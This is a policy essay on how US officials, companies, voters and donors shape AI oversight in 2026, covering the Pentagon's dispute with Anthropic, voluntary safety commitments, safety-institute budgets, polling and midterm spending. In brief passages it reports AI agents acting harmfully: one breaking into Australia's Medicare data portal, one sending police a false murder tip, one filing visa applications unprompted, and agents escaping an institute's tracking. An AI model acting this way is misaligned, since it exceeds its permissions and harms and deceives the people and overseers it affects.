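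The formal letter arrived on 4 March. Amodei argued that the law behind it applied only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei apologises for internal memo criticising Trump*. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

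The case shows that a president can hurt a developer within days, but it is poor evidence that he can protect the public from a runaway model, because he punished Anthropic for restricting what its model could do. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. Generals have good reason to fear that a supplier might interfere with a weapon in wartime. But the judges' reasoning also raises a difficulty for safety, because the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act want developers to keep much the same ability so that someone can shut down a model that goes wrong.

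Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that the government's treatment of Anthropic would discourage companies from speaking frankly with officials. That would be a serious problem for a policy that relies on companies reporting their own failures. Anthropic still reported its model's visa applications in October, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, but a company less publicly committed to safety might have kept quiet.

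The government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models before September. The ban is closer to the power Trump describes, since it kept a particular system out of use. It shows that officials can stop a model that worries them, but whether they would pick the right one in time depends on testing that companies may decline.

In early December the government tried a gentler approach. OpenAI and Anthropic had told officials that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA then asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 3 December White House officials and the companies repeated the government's view that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days later the companies said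 in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

This case shows the advantages of informal pressure. The companies volunteered what they knew, officials responded quickly, and fewer people saw the findings. Congress could not have passed a law that quickly. But the companies also decided how much of the NSA's request to accept. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that slowing the research would be a mistake, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. No procedure exists for weighing her view against the NSA's, and the public learned of the request from a newspaper.

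### How companies have kept earlier promises

The Accord follows an earlier set of voluntary promises that a president obtained from AI companies. In July 2023 Joe Biden announced commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and others joined later. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists their promises to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Fortune (2023) noted that the companies did not say who would audit them or hold them to account, a familiar omission.

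A year later MIT Technology Review assessed the results, which FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* summarises. Companies had made progress on cybersecurity, protection against threats from their own staff, watermarks, research into social risks, and testing by people who try to make a model misbehave. They had done less to report publicly what their systems could do and to let outsiders report problems. FedScoop also points out that nobody knows how much of the progress the promises caused, since companies might have done the same work anyway.

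A company gains directly from protecting its models against theft and finding faults before its customers do. It gains less from publishing its weaknesses, so it is more likely to neglect a promise to do so. The Accord has the same problem, because it does not require the companies to publish their audits.

The commitments Biden obtained from companies also depended on him. In November 2024, after Trump's election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep their promises, and only some said explicitly that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The public could not tell whether the companies that gave no answer had abandoned their promises. Companies' support for Trump's Accord could become just as uncertain after his term ends in January 2029, or sooner if he loses interest.

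People who rely on a company to tell them when its AI has harmed or deceived them may wait months, as three recent incidents show. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Philadelphia's police, who had marked the false murder tip from July as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported. The earliest of the visa applications was five months old when Anthropic told the State Department about them.

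Most of the delay passed before Anthropic noticed these incidents. It discovered them in late September and told officials at least a week later. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the time between discovery and disclosure. Better internal monitoring, the Accord's first layer, would do more to shorten the time before discovery if companies took it seriously.

Officials relying on their own vigilance would have missed both incidents. The State Department apparently did not realise that a machine had sent it 20 applications, and the police took the tip for ordinary junk.

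### Who has the money to check

A well-equipped public body could make up for some of this by testing models itself and checking the work of the auditors that companies hire. The Associated Press puts the annual budget of America's CAISI at about $10 million and that of Britain's AISI at roughly $80 million. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so it spends about 40 times as much per person, although most of the companies that need testing are American.

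Even AISI is small compared with the industry. Anthropic's contract with the consulting firm Accenture averages $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's budget. The maximum fine for one day under the FRONTIER Act could fund CAISI for a year.

The comparison understates American capacity in one respect. The NSA, which decides which models count as covered under the June order, has many skilled hackers and far more money than CAISI. But its expertise is in cyber operations. CAISI is better suited to testing whether a model deceives its developers or resists correction, and its $10 million has to pay for that and all its other work.

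A larger budget also doesn't guarantee good results. AISI lost track of its own agents for a time in July, and its directors see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. Like CAISI, it depends on companies for access to their models. More money would pay for more tests and better staff, but it wouldn't give AISI the right to examine a model that a company wants to withhold.

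### The case for starting with promises

Clayton and his colleagues can still make a good case for their approach, starting with its speed. The six companies signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei published his first essay, and they should have auditors by the end of 2026. Safety plans under the FRONTIER Act would probably not appear until 2028. Someone who fears serious damage in 2027 may value an imperfect audit that January more than a compulsory one after the danger has arrived.

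Voluntary standards are also easier to correct than laws. Officials and engineers can rewrite them after each incident, while a legislature may take years to replace an outdated measure such as training computation. This flexibility is valuable when nobody knows which tests work, but it also lets a company weaken a standard that has become inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

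Companies have their own reasons to behave well, because an agent that attacks strangers brings lawsuits, bad publicity and demands for regulation. Without being ordered to, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its October review, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord. But self-interest protects the public only as far as a company is harmed by its own mistakes, and it is weakest when a rival is about to release something better.

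The defence's last argument is that promises can lead to law. Trump and the companies wrote in the Accord that "over time" it might make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations. If companies work with auditors during 2027, Congress will know which controls are practical and what they cost, and firms that already comply will have less reason to resist. Clayton has said that his group will consider possible steps for Congress and that he expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did in finance, according to The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He has also compared AI to aviation, where he says the government promoted flying and safety at the same time.

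His comparisons support binding rules more than they support waiting for them. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when commercial flying was still new, and the act required federal licences for pilots and certificates of airworthiness for aircraft. The SEC, which Clayton once led, can fine companies and bar executives from running them. Banks discuss their risk models with the Federal Reserve, but the Fed can make them hold more capital if it isn't satisfied. In each case the government promoted an industry and could also stop people in it from putting others at risk.

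## How voters, money and elections shape what politicians say

Congress can give American officials that kind of authority over AI developers only if enough of its members want to, and members pay attention to voters and donors. These pressures help explain what politicians say about AI, but they don't determine whether it is true. Trump may be right about China even though he benefits from a rising stock market, and a Democrat who won votes by attacking technology companies may be right that AI is dangerous.

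### What Americans worry about

The AP-NORC Center, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent held that view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly.

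The centre also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was "extremely" or "very" important, with little difference between the parties. About as many gave that rating to protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But people did not have to give anything up to say human control mattered, and some may have been thinking of an employer who lets software choose staff rather than an AI system that nobody can shut down.

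Other polls asked about loss of control more directly, and found that this fear is widespread but slightly less common than fear of misuse or unemployment. CBS News and the pollster YouGov questioned 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a year earlier, 67 per cent of Americans said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control, while 71 per cent were concerned about permanent job losses (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025).

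These fears are hard to separate. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that in June 2026, 53 per cent of Americans feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. The CBS poll found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick their two greatest concerns. Safety and security came first with 44 per cent, but that answer covered scams, cyberattacks and weapons as well as AI threatening humanity. Economic harm and harm to society, which included students failing to develop skills, each got 35 per cent. A politician who promises "AI safety" can appeal to all of these people without saying which danger a new law would reduce.

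Voters were already uneasy about the pace of AI in 2023. In July of that year, 72 per cent wanted slower development, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), although the think tank that commissioned the survey favours caution. In January 2026, six in ten voters told Fox News that AI use was moving too quickly, close to the share AP-NORC found in September. The bigger change in 2026 was in how much people cared. Navigator Research regularly asks Americans which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share naming AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. Inflation was still far ahead at 61 per cent.

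Most Americans also want more regulation. In an October poll by Navigator Research, 66 per cent wanted more and 12 per cent wanted less, with majorities of Democrats (74 per cent), Republicans (61 per cent) and independents (56 per cent) wanting more. Democratic pollsters run Navigator, but a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May had a similar result. Nearly eight in ten thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Fox News, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

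Support for a slowdown is less firm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent said it would be bad. The remaining third were unsure or did not answer, so debate could still sway many people.

### Whom they trust to manage it

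Many people who want AI regulation doubt the government's ability to regulate. In the January poll, 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, however, 57 per cent were confident. AI companies face similar doubts. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

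When Navigator Research let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts outside government and the industry. A third chose a new federal agency, and 21 per cent chose AI companies. Outside audits therefore fit public opinion, which may be why both the FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord include them.

Trump's claim that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs has narrower appeal. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025 only 11 per cent of voters thought the president should oversee AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 per cent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67 per cent disapproved. But this disapproval had not turned into trust in Democrats. While 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither party.

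An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March had also found the parties almost level. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct it, called the issue "up for grabs", according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). This may help explain why Hakeem Jeffries and Mike Johnson both promised action in September without naming a rule, since almost every voter likes safety but a specific rule draws opposition.

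### Safety against beating China

Several pollsters have asked Americans to weigh caution against the race with China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports the results from one of them, Change Research.

| Poll | Sample | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for careful development |
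| Change Research (Swartz), 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times), ended 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% for safety |

Words such as "careful" and "responsible" make one answer sound more attractive, so the Fox and Reuters results probably overstate how much Americans would give up. The Change Research question is a better test because it includes the possible downside. Even then, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, although they were less keen than Democrats or independents.

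Most people in the CBS poll wanted AI development to slow down, but most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down too or the American lead is large enough that the country can give up some of it. Trump can fairly cite the poll as support for staying ahead of China, and Amodei can fairly cite it as support for slowing down.

Republicans and Democrats differ more on how important it is for America to lead in AI than on AI safety. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. It also found that 36 per cent of adults thought China was more advanced, while only 12 per cent thought America was. Most measurements put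 America ahead by several months. Politicians who warn that regulation would end America's lead are therefore addressing many people who think China is already ahead.

Republicans and Democrats also differ on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In the May Fox poll, six in ten Democrats preferred coordination and six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently, while voters overall split almost evenly. Trump's attacks on "globalist regulation" therefore match Republican voters' views better than his remark about a hoax does.

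GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, tested whether talk of a race changes opinions. Researchers randomly assigned Americans to read different messages about competition with China, then asked how far they agreed that America should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Most of the messages changed little, but a warning about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The result is old and concerns military spending, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of whether the claim "whoever wins AI, wins" reduces support for regulation.

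### Opinion in Britain, Germany and China

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and China. Each person repeatedly chose between two invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers measured the effect of each feature by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it.

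Putting safety ahead of innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, equivalent to a choice rate of about 56 per cent rather than 44 per cent. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. People in China also leaned towards safety, but the effect was too weak to rule out chance. The proposals concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, so the results show a general preference for caution rather than a fear that frontier models will escape.

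British and German respondents preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Burnham's search for a global agreement therefore fits public opinion in Britain better than in China or the United States, the two countries whose consent he most needs.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Politicians spend much of their time with such people, which might be one reason governments put more weight on innovation than voters do.

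Trust in government varies even more between countries. A KPMG study published in February 2023, which Axios summarised, found that 86 per cent of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government.

### How companies promoted the race

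If most voters put safety first, public opinion alone cannot explain why so many American politicians talk about beating China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies and investors promoted the idea because it served their interests. In 2017, the year China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

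Other executives used the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's Action Plan, and cited competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

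Companies that shared a view of the AI race had different ideas about how to win it, often in line with their business interests. Anthropic wanted to deny chips to its Chinese competitors, and Biden's officials took a similar view. Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world, which was closer to David Sacks's view. Several of Trump's advisers had worked for or invested in companies with a stake in the outcome. Sacks had invested in Meta and Musk's xAI, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which has large Pentagon contracts.

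Transformer discloses a connection of its own. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and also paid for some of the think-tank work behind Biden's chip controls. That is a reason to read the account with care, but the account also criticises this network, which makes simple bias a less convincing explanation.

Politicians did not need companies to give them the idea that the United States could lose AI leadership to China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* found that the Republican senator Ted Cruz was already warning about this in 2016, before China published its AI plan. The argument for staying ahead can also be right even when the people making it profit from it. Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat, told Roll Call that leading in AI is essential because China uses technology to monitor its citizens and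 suppress dissent.

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepted that the competition was real but said politicians used it "to unlock" policies that deserve to be judged separately. Republicans in Congress have cited the race in support of coal, faster permits and weaker environmental rules for mineral refineries, while the Democrat Gregory Meeks cited it in support of tighter chip exports. Because politicians use the same argument for such different policies, a listener can't tell from it alone what each policy would do for safety.

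Transformer also doubts that China is racing towards the same goal. China's main AI strategy aims to spread the technology through the economy and never mentions superintelligence, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, though, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build human-level AI. China could also gain a military or commercial advantage without aiming for superintelligence. The evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that countries are racing towards a single goal, but a weaker reason to stop worrying about Chinese AI.

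Talk of a race may make cooperation harder. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### Growth, share prices and data centres

Governments also have economic reasons to resist a slowdown. Gold (2025) noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that by the end of 2025 AI had become a major driver of the American stock market and Nvidia the first company worth $5 trillion. Investors see data centre construction as a pillar of the wider economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Texas alone expects to host about a quarter of the American data centre capacity due to open by 2030. If companies came to expect slower progress, they might cancel some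 of this construction. Share prices could then fall, along with many people's retirement savings, and a president who called AI the golden goose would get much of the blame.

The size of that effect is uncertain. Companies also need data centres to run the models they already sell, and Anthropic's share price rose on the day the company delayed its next model. A short delay or a duty to report incidents would probably have little effect on construction, but a long pause in training could have a large one.

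Many voters do not feel that they share in the growth. In April 2026, 42 per cent said that AI hurt the national economy and 27 per cent that it helped, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. McGuire, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *The Coming AI Backlash* that this discontent makes refusing to regulate a risky way to protect the industry. He thinks that the longer Congress waits, the more likely it is to respond to a crisis with a hasty law, which could protect people badly and still damage American companies. He also wants to maximise America's lead over China.

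### What candidates said in 2026

Candidates in the November midterm elections talked about data centres far more than about loss of control. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio for the Democrats, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made opposition to data centres central to their campaigns. Hinojosa's Republican opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, but Hinojosa called this a pause "in name only", Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Trump kept supporting data centres. He said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have one, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

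A few candidates did raise the larger danger. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, criticized technology tycoons as much as the technology, saying that the tycoons were building bunkers while warning that their own AI might cause human extinction. Superville and Tang reported that Barack Obama had advised Democrats in September to campaign on AI with a plan covering safety, children and jobs.

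Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, said that the "beat China" message had not resonated at all in places where the party needed it to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

### What the AI groups bought

AI companies and investors have funded groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, and its main donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Public First supports stricter regulation, and half of the $80 million that its main committee raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Candidates backed by Public First therefore also benefit from industry money, and critics who suspect Anthropic of wanting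 rules that suit itself can point to these donations.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores |

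Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. Most of those it backed in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The losers included Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

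Bores was the most important target. As a state legislator he had written New York's RAISE Act, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The side backing him spent almost twice as much as the side opposing him, so money alone did not decide the race. The victory also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI's staff protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

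Both groups then became more cautious. Together they put $50.7 million into primaries, but by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to HR NEWS (2026), *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, which cites an analysis by The Intercept. In some places, Leading the Future had avoided the subject of AI from the start. Its first advertisement in Texas did not mention AI directly and praised investment in American technology to beat China, Gold reported. The group's strategists evidently thought a message about beating China would appeal more to Republican voters than one about AI.

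Candidates did not always agree with the groups that spent money to support them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he later came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's donors oppose.

### What the results can show

Local votes are the clearest evidence. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on restricting data centres and sided against the industry in 40, although other trackers give slightly different counts. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed having data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment and 13 per cent a broad distrust of AI and its industry, Talking Points Memo reported. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its water use may have no opinion on whether an AI system could escape.

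The congressional results are harder to interpret. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, but voters could name several factors. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press analysis published by Boston 25 News, emphasised inflation, corruption and weak Republican candidates. NBC, CBS and the Associated Press shared one large survey of voters, so matching figures from them are not independent evidence.

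Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic in the August survey, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. That does not show the issue changed votes, since people who already preferred a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted Republican. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology policy group, dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting" and called the result a verdict on Trump and the economy. He is probably right about the main cause, but data centres may still have decided some close races, because they made electricity prices a local issue.

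Politicians will act on what they believe voters meant. Greg Casar, a sponsor of the proposed ban on superintelligence, called the election results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. But a donor who cannot win a close election can still help stop a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted at this after the election when he reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes in the Senate.
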